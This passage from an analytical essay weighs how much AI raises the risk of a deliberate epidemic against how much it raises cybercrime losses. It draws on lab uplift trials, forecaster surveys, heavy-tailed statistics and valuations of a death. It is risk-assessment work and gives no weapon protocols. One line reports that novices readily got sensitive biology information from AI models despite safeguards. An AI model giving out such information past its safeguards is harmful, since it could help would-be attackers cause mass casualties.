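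AI passing the test so early may mean that the test is a poorer guide to danger than it seemed, so the risk is not necessarily 1.5% already. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a newer survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken some months after o3 had matched virologists on the test. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The panels in the two surveys differed, but a fivefold rise in risk should still have been visible, which suggests that forecasters did not simply move to the higher figure.

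Individual forecasters in the newer survey also disagreed widely, so the 0.3% midpoint is not a consensus. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

### The laboratory trial

The best direct evidence on uplift comes from a trial that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), of which Righetti is a senior author, describes how 153 novices were randomly divided into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, without safety classifiers. Most of the novices were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

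Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no technical instruction. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

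Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results are no evidence of uplift, but so few people succeeded that they are also weak evidence against it. They are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

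Partial results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

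The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide their work, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could study only during sessions and had only eight weeks, while someone determined to succeed might keep going for longer.

Rodriguez and colleagues later worked out how much of the failure came from bad information. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials had chosen correctly. But many had ordered several pieces, and their notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination. Another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the 29 people left with a workable plan,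 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. But good advice could plausibly have raised success on this task a lot, and the researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that led to the bad plans.

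### How forecasters reacted to the trial

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the trial's main result. The table gives the median forecasts of how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

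The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices most, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a difficult virology test, but they were too quick to expect it to help beginners in a laboratory. These errors bias an estimate of AI risk in opposite directions, so we cannot correct the forecasts by moving them all up or all down.

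Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started with a lower median, 0.18%, which then fell to 0.10%. That is some reason to prefer the lower forecasts, but predicting a laboratory trial well does not require insight into terrorists.

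The researchers also asked for forecasts under more alarming trial results. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast would be 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, the median would be 1.3%, close to the 2025 panel's forecast of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza.

These increases are smaller than the one in Righetti's model, where a gain of 10 percentage points among graduates, with other changes, adds 0.9 points to the yearly risk. The forecasters added about 0.4 points for a gain of 20, partly because they were forecasting a different total, which includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states. They may also have expected companies to keep safeguards in place, whereas Righetti's estimate assumes none. They probably also thought that a lack of laboratory skill stops attacks less often than his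 model implies.

### Tests on computers and on paper

AI has helped novices much more in tests that involve no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

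A few participants found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. Even so, the gain in accuracy on written questions was fourfold, compared with a gain of perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory trial, which used models of about the same age.

AI companies have mostly tested whether their models help people write plans. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials of its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models found considerable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But previous uplift studies had only about eight to ten participants each.

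*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study by Amazon's researchers, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study compared people who planned with a pre-release model, people who used only the internet, and people who used the internet first and then revised their plans with the model. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They rated some plans written with AI as equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons. That finding applies to one company's model, and other models may be more helpful.

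The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, uses a different baseline, the existing model Kimi K3. Reflection's researchers compared it with an early version of their new model by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The sample was small, the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

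Evidence on the newest models is mixed. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision the scientists had made, and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The decisions, in drug discovery and genomics, had new answers, so they may be harder than following a published method.

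The UK AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). However, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they ask better questions and notice more mistakes. If so, trials on beginners understate how much AI helps the science graduates who matter most in Righetti's model.

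### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics first question the quality of the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on chatbots and specialised biological design tools, and found that it was at an early stage and often speculative or weak in its methods. Researchers have since run larger controlled studies, so this criticism is now somewhat weaker. But the result that best supports the sceptics so far comes from the largest trial in a real laboratory.

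The trial only partly supports the sceptics' argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the novices without AI grew human cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because it relies on such knowledge. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so people may learn some manual skills from videos. This fits the view of Jia and colleagues that inexperience is a weak barrier. Yet only about one in 17 participants completed the whole core sequence, even with the materials provided. A series of moderately difficult tasks can stop most people even when some people can do each task.

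The argument from intent is harder to test. Williams reports that many participants in the 2022 tournament doubted that biological weapons were useful to anyone, because an attacker cannot aim a contagious disease. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want biological weapons as a deterrent.

How much AI changes the risk depends on why so few people have tried. According to Righetti, the most common explanation is that the difficulty of the work is part of the reason. If that is right, making the work easier would lead to more attempts, as his model assumes. But AI would change much less if most terrorists would have no use for an epidemic even if they could cause one.

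We cannot yet tell from AI companies' records which of these explanations is right. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Researchers can do dangerous work without wanting to hurt anyone, so these cases cannot be used to count would-be attackers.

Sceptics also dispute how far AI can design new viruses, the ability that almost quadruples expected deaths in Righetti's model. A team led by Samuel King reported using an AI model of genetic sequences to create new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger eukaryote argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) that the results were not really novel. The blogger compares the work to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem, asking it for a poem with the same plot and opening line,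 and crediting it with writing poetry. But the blogger also expects that AI may become able to design novel viruses, and wants this research to stop.

### Which way to move the estimate

The trial is a reason to estimate well below Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year for the AI models of mid-2025. If AI raised laboratory success 1.4-fold for everyone and changed nothing else in his model, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.21%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to about 2,800 a year, an increase of about 800. A 2.6-fold rise in laboratory success, the top of the trial's range, would bring expected deaths to about 5,200 a year, an increase of about 3,200. The increases would be larger if those models also made people more willing to attempt an attack or better at the other steps.

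The estimate should be higher for the models of late 2026. These models give better advice on a step that half of the AI users who attempted it could not complete, and people with more training may use that advice better than the trial's novices could. The forecasters' prediction that only 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat now looks low, because they made it before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures came from bad information.

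A reasonable central guess is that today's best models, without safeguards, add 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. The upper figure is what the forecasters added for a fivefold gain in the laboratory. At the ratio of deaths to risk in Righetti's model, this increase would cause roughly 1,300 to 5,300 extra deaths a year, though the true value could easily be outside that range. His estimate of 12,000 is still fair for AI that meets his thresholds, but no published trial has yet shown that a model does. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, that would be a good reason to raise the estimate most of the way to his.

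## Why a few extreme outcomes decide the average

To forecast extra deaths, researchers need the added chance of an epidemic and the average number of people an epidemic kills. The average is hard to estimate, even with many past epidemics to draw on, because most killed thousands of people and a few killed tens of millions. The estimate depends mostly on how researchers treat those few.

### What a heavy tail does to an average

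Some quantities, such as height, stay close to their average. The tallest of a thousand adults is less than a quarter taller than the average, so adding that person to a group hardly changes the group's average height. But if a billionaire joins a thousand people with ordinary savings, the group's average wealth rises by about a million dollars, although nobody has become richer. Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, which means a few extreme values account for much or most of the total.

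The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. It has a minimum size *m*, and the chance that an event is at least as large as *x* is

P(size ≥ *x*) = (*m* ÷ *x*)^α

The tail exponent, α (alpha), determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. If α is 1, events at least ten times as large are ten times as rare. If α is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare.

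Larger epidemics add less to the average than smaller ones if the exponent α is above 1, and more if it is below 1. For example, if α is 2, epidemics that kill 1 to 10 million people are a hundred times as rare as those that kill a tenth as many, so they add only a tenth as much to the average. If α is 0.5, they are about three times as rare but ten times as deadly, so they add about three times as much, and the next tenfold step adds three times as much again. In that case, the average would be infinite if deaths had no upper limit. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the average is finite, but it depends on where the limit lies.

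Suppose that every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, that deaths follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5, and that no epidemic exceeds some maximum. For this exponent, the average has a simple formula:

average = √(minimum × maximum)

If the worst possible epidemic kills 100 million people, the average death toll is 1 million. If the worst kills 1 billion, the average is 3.2 million. The median is about 40,000 in both cases. The average therefore depends heavily on the assumed worst case, which has almost no effect on the death toll of a typical epidemic.

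The table repeats the calculation for two higher exponents.

| Tail exponent | Median deaths | Average if the worst epidemic kills 100 million | Average if the worst epidemic kills 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 0.7 | 27,000 | 350,000 | 710,000 |
| 1.5 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

With an exponent of 0.5 and a maximum of 100 million, only 2% of epidemics kill more than 10 million people, but they cause 69% of all deaths. A historian with records of ten epidemics from this distribution would have an 80% chance of seeing none that large, and would probably put the average much too low.

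### Deaths in past epidemics

Epidemics tend to have heavy tails because infections multiply. If one epidemic doubles every five days and another every four, then after 100 days the first has grown by a factor of about 1 million and the second by a factor of about 34 million. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) notes that death tolls can therefore vary enormously even when growth rates stay within a narrow range.

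*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. By the paper's central estimates, the Black Death caused 39% of all the deaths, and without it the average would be 3 million. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 flu and HIV/AIDS together caused 82% of the deaths.

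"Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases" estimates a tail exponent of 0.62 for epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. With the world's population as the maximum death toll, the model gives an average of 20.1 million deaths for these epidemics. The recorded average is lower, at 13.9 million, because the model allows for epidemics worse than any so far. The exponent stayed below 1 when each death toll was randomly changed by up to 20%, and when up to seven epidemics were dropped at random. But its margin of error runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so the records do not prove that the exponent is below 1.

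*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found no firm evidence of a power law. The exponent depends on which epidemics count as the tail. It is 0.34 for those with more than about 33,000 deaths, 0.45 for those with more than about 360,000, and above 1 for the very largest. A true power law would give roughly the same exponent each time. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the data equally well, and its average is finite even if the death toll has no maximum.

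A finite average can still be very large. Corral calculated the expected final death toll of an epidemic that has already killed 1 million people, and the result depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. The lognormal curve gives 109 million, whereas the 18 past epidemics that killed at least 1 million people killed 21 million on average. A power law with an exponent below 1 and no maximum gives an infinite expected toll.

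The data are also patchy. The list contains only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, but 11 epidemics since 2008. Corral names ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people but are not on the list. People were more likely to record huge epidemics than small ones, so the gaps probably make the average too high. Dropping epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, cannot correct for this bias.

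There is also a theoretical argument for a power law. When an epidemic grows large, people take precautions, which may reduce the number of people each patient infects to about one. In a simple model of an epidemic at that point, the tail exponent is 0.5, the value in the example above. Corral considers this model highly idealised. For example, the exponent would be higher if a few patients infected very large numbers of people.

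*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a longer list of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with full data on deaths and duration for 182 of them. The list stops at 1945 because vaccines and new treatments ended many later epidemics. The paper reports a tail exponent of 0.71 for intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The exponent for total deaths could differ, because an epidemic that lasts three years kills three times as many people as a one-year epidemic of the same intensity.

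In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) used a corrected version of that work to estimate the world's expected losses from future epidemics. They set the maximum at the intensity of the 1918 flu, using the highest credible estimate of its deaths, 100 million, which is equivalent to about 140 million deaths a year in today's population. They then tried other maximums. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from their figures: the loss due to deaths, without the allowance for growing incomes, divided by their value per death.

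| Maximum intensity | Expected loss per year | Implied deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of the 1918 flu | $494 billion | 156,000 |
| That of the 1918 flu | $712 billion | 240,000 |
| Twice that of the 1918 flu | $836 billion | 295,000 |
| No maximum short of human extinction | $1,486 billion | 592,000 |

From the first row to the last, expected deaths almost quadruple, although all four rows use the same historical data.

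Lost economic output depends much less on the maximum. From data on five past epidemics, Glennerster and colleagues estimated that an epidemic ten times as deadly reduces output by only about three times as much. Very deadly epidemics therefore stand out less in lost output than in deaths, and the tail exponent for lost output is about 1.5. Removing the maximum raises expected output losses only from $112 billion to $118 billion a year.

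Righetti used these studies to choose an average death toll for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Most of the averages he compared were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he left out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He chose 2.5 million, more than twice the highest average without those epidemics. The forecasters he surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical pattern implies. One possible reason is that a virus that deadly would be very hard to design. This suggests 2.5 million is on the high side for lone attackers, unless AI also helps them find new viruses.

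### Stolen records and cyber losses

Some cyber losses have tails about as heavy as those of epidemics. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost control of personal data such as credit card numbers. For incidents with more than about 70,000 stolen identities, the tail exponent was 0.7 ± 0.1. The largest incident, at the retailer TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million identities. The pattern held across businesses, schools and universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

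With an exponent that low, the total number of stolen identities grows faster than the number of incidents. Doubling the number of incidents multiplies that total by about 2.7, because a longer list is more likely to include a record-breaking theft. Maillart and Sornette tested the power law against one alternative curve and found it sufficient for the larger incidents. But their test does not rule out a lognormal distribution, the alternative that Corral found for epidemics.

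These figures count identities, not dollars. A thief with 90 million card numbers cannot use them all, so cost probably grows more slowly than the number stolen. If cost grew with the square root of that number, for example, its exponent would be 1.4, and the average would depend little on the worst case. Losses from fraud against individuals are also limited, since victims cannot lose more than they own or can borrow.

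Insurers worry about heavy tails because they rely on averages. When losses are thin-tailed, insuring more clients makes the average claim easier to predict. If the tail exponent is below 1, however, adding clients also makes the worst case larger, and the average claim does not stabilize. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) adds that cyber losses are often linked, so many clients may claim at once. According to its review, earlier research had shown that the tails were heavy but had not proved when an insurer could profitably pool such risks.

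Even by conservative estimates, though, cybercrime costs about ten times as much per year as any single incident has so far, according to Lukosiute and colleagues. On their $500 billion baseline, a $10 billion worm is 2% of one year's losses, whereas the Black Death caused 39% of the recorded epidemic deaths in more than two thousand years. Even the most severe Lloyd's scenario, a $193 billion worm, would add only about $2 billion a year to the average if it happened once a century. The assumed worst case therefore has very little effect on an estimate of the harm from cybercrime as a whole, although it greatly affects an estimate for worms alone.

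### A median is not an expected value

Righetti's main result for AI that helps with laboratory work and planning is 14,000 deaths a year. He describes this as the expected number, but it is the median of his simulations. Expected harm is the mean, which, unlike the median, depends on how large the highest results are. If three simulations gave 2,000, 14,000 and 200,000 deaths, the median would be 14,000 and the mean would be 72,000.

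Multiplying the model's 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic by its average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 26,000 deaths a year. This is closer to an expected value, but it isn't one, because the 1.05% is a median and the simulated chances are also skewed towards high values.

To estimate the mean from the published figures, we have to assume a shape for the whole distribution. The calculation here assumes a lognormal distribution with a median of 14,000 and a 90% interval as wide, in proportional terms, as the published one (1,200 to 305,000). The mean of a lognormal distribution is

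mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the results. A 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so

σ = ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.68

and the mean is about 58,000 deaths a year. The same calculation for a world without the AI capability gives about 8,000.

| Deaths per year | Without the AI capability | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
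| Median of the simulations | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Median chance × average death toll | 3,750 | 26,000 | 22,000 |
| Mean, assuming a lognormal distribution | 8,000 | 58,000 | 50,000 |

AI multiplies deaths by about seven in every row, but the absolute increase is four times as large in the last row as in the first. The commonly quoted figure of $100 billion a year comes from the first row.

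The mean of 58,000 is sensitive to the assumed shape of the distribution. About half of it comes from the highest 5% of results, in which several inputs are unusually bad at once. If results above 305,000 were impossible, the mean would be about 33,000. The published interval extends further above the median than a lognormal distribution would, so the curve does not fit all three published numbers exactly. As a check, the same formula applied to the chance of an epidemic alone gives a mean of about 2.6% a year. Multiplying that by 2.5 million deaths gives 65,000, which is reasonably close to 58,000.

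The higher mean follows from Righetti's own ranges, not from new evidence of danger. An estimator who becomes less sure and widens a range raises the mean, even if the median stays the same. The ranges also start from central values that may be too high, such as the rate at which graduates attempt attacks. Even so, the mean is the right figure to compare with other expected harms, and a rough estimate of it is more useful for that than a precise median.

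The reviewers' median increase of 6,000 deaths a year has the same problem. The lognormal calculation gives an increase of about 31,000 a year, from 14,000 to 45,000. It is less reliable here because each end of the reviewers' interval is the median answer to a separate question.

The earlier guess for today's best AI models without safeguards, 1,300 to 5,300 extra deaths a year, was based on the model's medians. Using an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic also raises this estimate, to between 2,500 and 10,000.

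The choice between median and mean matters much less for cybercrime than for the biological model, where the mean is about four times the median. If $500 billion is the median cybercrime loss and the 90% interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion, the same formula gives a mean of about $640 billion, which is 28% higher. The $500 billion estimate may also already be close to a mean, because it comes from average losses in surveys.

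### Poor records and missing events

Cybercrime is hard to measure, but it has already happened to millions of people. Researchers could narrow the range of estimates by surveying more people and companies, especially large companies, and by using the same definitions every year. Lukosiute and colleagues call for comparable data from more countries, because their estimate scales up British and American losses to the whole world. Researchers can do all this without waiting for an unusual event, but surveys would still miss giant computer worms because they are so rare.

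No such survey is possible for deliberate epidemics, because none has happened. Historians could improve the record of natural epidemics, as Corral urges, but they would still be describing diseases that nobody chose or designed, many from before modern medicine. Righetti thinks governments may be able to learn more about attackers' intentions than outside researchers, because governments have access to private information.

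The widths of the intervals reflect this difference. The top of the range is ten times the bottom for the cost of cybercrime, and about 250 times the bottom for yearly deaths with the AI capability. Better surveys would probably shift the cyber estimate modestly, but a few discoveries about would-be attackers could raise or lower the biological estimate severalfold.

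## Putting deaths and dollars in one unit, and comparing

Researchers measure cybercrime in dollars and epidemics in deaths, so comparing the two requires putting a dollar value on a death. Governments have such values, but the values differ so much that the choice between them can determine which harm appears larger.

### How governments price a death

In cost-benefit analysis, the value of a statistical life is the dollar amount a government assigns to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to cut their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, they would pay $8.75 million in total to prevent one death on average. The figure is not a price on any particular person, because nobody knows in advance whose death would be prevented.

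Righetti uses $8.75 million. For the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his main scenario, the calculation is

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

which he rounds to $100 billion. Divided among everyone alive, that is about $13 per person per year to avoid a one-in-680,000 chance of dying.

He started from $7 million for 2020, the middle of the range that federal guidance said most US agencies used, and adjusted it for inflation. The result is now low by American standards. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. The central value comes from a review of willingness-to-pay studies that arrived at $9 million for 2013, which the department has since raised by about 55% for inflation and higher real earnings. The US Department of Transportation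 has its own series, published in *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated every year), which lists $14.2 million for 2025 and $11.6 million for 2020.

At $14.1 million per death, 12,000 deaths cost $169 billion. The health department's low and high values give $79 billion and $258 billion.

The health department's values come from studies of people whose average age was 40, but an epidemic might mostly kill the old or the young. For such cases, Kearsley gives a value of $611,000 per year of life, with future years discounted at 3%. At that rate, a death costs about $7.3 million if the victim loses 15 years of life and about $15.7 million if the victim loses 50. Victims of past epidemics have lost between 15 and 50 years each, so their ages could change the total by a factor of about two.

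### American prices and world incomes

Most people who would die in a worldwide epidemic live outside the United States, and many are much poorer than Americans. Righetti lists several lower values for a death that might suit the world as a whole. The table applies them to his estimate of 12,000 deaths.

| Value per death | Basis | Cost of 12,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | A value that varies with each country's income | $16 billion |
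| $1.5 million | Four times average world consumption for each of 30 lost years | $18 billion |
| $3 million | $100,000 for each of 30 lost years, using data from rich and poorer countries | $36 billion |
| $8.75 million | Righetti's choice, from older US guidance | $105 billion |
| $14.1 million | US health department, 2026 | $169 billion |

In his appendix, he marks $3 million per death as the preferred value but then uses $8.75 million. He also gives two totals for an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, $23 trillion and $9 trillion. The first is consistent with $8.75 million per death plus economic damage, and the second with $3 million.

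The best argument for a lower value of a statistical life is that Lukosiute and colleagues scale up cybercrime losses by GDP, so their estimate already reflects world incomes. Output per person in the United States is about 6.3 times the world average. If the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, $8.75 million for an American corresponds to a world average of about $1.4 million, and $14.1 million corresponds to about $2.2 million. The US health department assumes that the value rises in proportion to earnings over time, though it does not apply that rule to other countries.

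Many people would object to valuing a Kenyan's life below an American's. They can value every death at $8.75 million, but then they should also account for the fact that, as Righetti points out, losing $100 hurts a Kenyan farmer much more than a New York banker. Suppose that losing 1% of one's income is equally bad for everyone, and that people everywhere lose the same share of their income to cybercrime. Valuing everyone's losses as if they had American incomes would then multiply the cyber total by 6.3 too.

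Both of these methods are consistent. Compared with the usual mixture, which values deaths at American rates and cyber losses at local ones, they reduce the weight of epidemics relative to cybercrime about sixfold. The usual mixture is still a useful starting point because the well-known $100 billion figure depends on it.

### Harms that the dollar figures leave out

Righetti estimates that business closures and people staying at home cost $0.57 million per death in an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, or $1.4 trillion altogether. At that rate, 12,000 deaths a year would add about $7 billion. This would raise the total by 7% if each death is valued at $8.75 million, or by 44% at $1.3 million.

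The cost per death is lower in larger epidemics. In a 2006 economic model, an epidemic that kills a hundred times as many people costs only thirteen times as much.

He mentions illness and lost schooling but does not give them a dollar value. The US health department values a year in full health at $726,000. If survivors lost a total of one healthy year for every death, illness would add about 5% to the $14.1 million cost of each death, though lasting disability among many survivors could add much more. Lost schooling is harder to value because most of the cost comes years later, in lower earnings.

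The omissions are proportionately larger for cybercrime, mainly because fraud distresses its victims. *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026), a British government report, estimates that fraudsters took £3.2 billion from individuals in England and Wales in the year to March 2024. It puts the cost of emotional harm at a further £1.9 billion, lost work at £1.1 billion and health care at £0.9 billion. It values the emotional harm by multiplying the chance that a victim suffers fear, depression or anxiety by the resulting fall in quality of life, how long it lasts, and £70,000, the value of a year in full health.

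If the ratio of distress to money lost is the same in the rest of the world, the $200 billion that individuals lose each year comes with another $120 billion of distress. The British consumer organisation Which? got a higher figure from more than 17,000 responses to a crime survey. It valued the lower life satisfaction of scam victims at £2,509 each, about two and a half times the average loss of £1,008 that Cornwell and Watkins report. At that ratio, distress worldwide would be worth $500 billion a year, as much as the entire cyber baseline. The analysis controlled for other differences between victims and non-victims, but its estimate may still be too high if unhappy people are easier to scam.

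The comparison also depends on the dollar value of a healthy year. The British £70,000 is about $90,000, an eighth of the American value. If an epidemic death is valued at $14.1 million, a fraud victim's depression should be valued on the same American scale, which would raise the $120 billion to nearly $1 trillion.

Fraud also makes people wary of banking and shopping online, but Lukosiute and colleagues do not put a figure on that lost trust. It is easier to put a rough dollar value on the forced labour in scam compounds. If a year of captivity is as bad as losing half a year of healthy life, the harm to about 220,000 captives in Myanmar and Cambodia comes to $11 billion a year at $100,000 per year of life, or $80 billion at the American value of a healthy year. This harm is part of the baseline, and it is unclear whether AI would add to it.

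Hospital deaths caused by ransomware add little to the total. A rough estimate of 95 deaths among older Americans over six years comes to about $140 million a year if each death is valued at $8.75 million. Even if the world total were twenty times as high, it would add less than 1% to the cyber baseline.

### Is stolen money a loss to society?

If a fraudster takes $1,000 from a pensioner, economists call it a transfer, because the fraudster gains what the pensioner loses. Cost-benefit analysis normally ignores transfers and counts only resources used up or destroyed, such as the hours a technician spends rebuilding a network.

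Official estimates of the cost of crime follow this rule only in part. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) excludes insurance payouts as transfers between insurers and victims, but counts stolen property as a cost to society. Cornwell and Watkins also count the money that fraudsters take but leave out bank refunds, because including both would count the same loss twice.

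Three arguments support counting stolen money as a loss to society. Many people think a thief's gain should carry no weight. Gangs also spend much of what they take on buildings, guards, bribes and money laundering, which uses up labour and materials that could have gone to something useful. Losing one's savings also usually hurts more than the same sum benefits a crime boss. These arguments do not prove that society loses exactly a dollar for each dollar stolen, but they make zero a poor estimate too.

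Treating all stolen money as a transfer would cut the $500 billion baseline roughly in half. The $200 billion for individuals would disappear because criminals took all of it. Of the $200 billion for businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues attribute about $125 billion to repairs and other response costs, so at most $75 billion went to criminals. The remaining $125 billion to $200 billion for businesses, plus $100 billion for defence, would total $225 billion to $300 billion.

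But anyone who excludes the money taken because it is not a real loss should include the distress, lost work and health care, which are real losses. In the British figures, these come to about £4 billion, or 1.25 times the money taken. Applying the same ratio to $200 billion gives $250 billion, which brings the total back to between $475 billion and $550 billion.

Counting the stolen money and ignoring these other harms gives about the same total as counting the harms and ignoring the money. That is partly luck, and it relies on British ratios and the lower British price for a healthy year. Still, $500 billion is a reasonable baseline for people on either side of the argument. Counting both would give about $750 billion.

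### The comparison

The table multiplies the central estimate of the cybercrime baseline, and both ends of its 90% interval, by three example uplifts.

| Cybercrime baseline per year | 2% uplift | 20% uplift | 100% uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

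For biology, the added harm is the number of extra deaths multiplied by the value of each. The next table prices three readings of Righetti's model at $8.75 million per death. It also gives the break-even uplift, which is the percentage by which AI would have to raise cybercrime to add as much harm:

break-even uplift = extra deaths × value per death ÷ cybercrime baseline

| Reading of the model | Extra deaths per year | Added harm per year | Break-even, $100 billion baseline | Break-even, $500 billion baseline | Break-even, $1 trillion baseline |
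|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the simulations | 12,000 | $105 billion | 105% | 21% | 11% |
| Product of the central inputs | 22,500 | $197 billion | 197% | 39% | 20% |
| Estimated mean | 49,700 | $435 billion | 435% | 87% | 44% |

Expected harm is a mean, so the last row is the best to use, even though it depends on an assumed shape for the distribution. The cyber baseline should therefore also be a mean. If $500 billion is a median, the mean is about $640 billion, and the break-even uplift is 68% instead of 87%.

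AI has probably not raised cybercrime by that much so far, since losses reported to the FBI rose by only 26% in 2025 for all reasons combined. But these biological figures are for AI that can teach science graduates to make a virus, so today's cybercrime is the wrong comparison. By the time such a system exists, AI may also have become much more useful to hackers and fraudsters.

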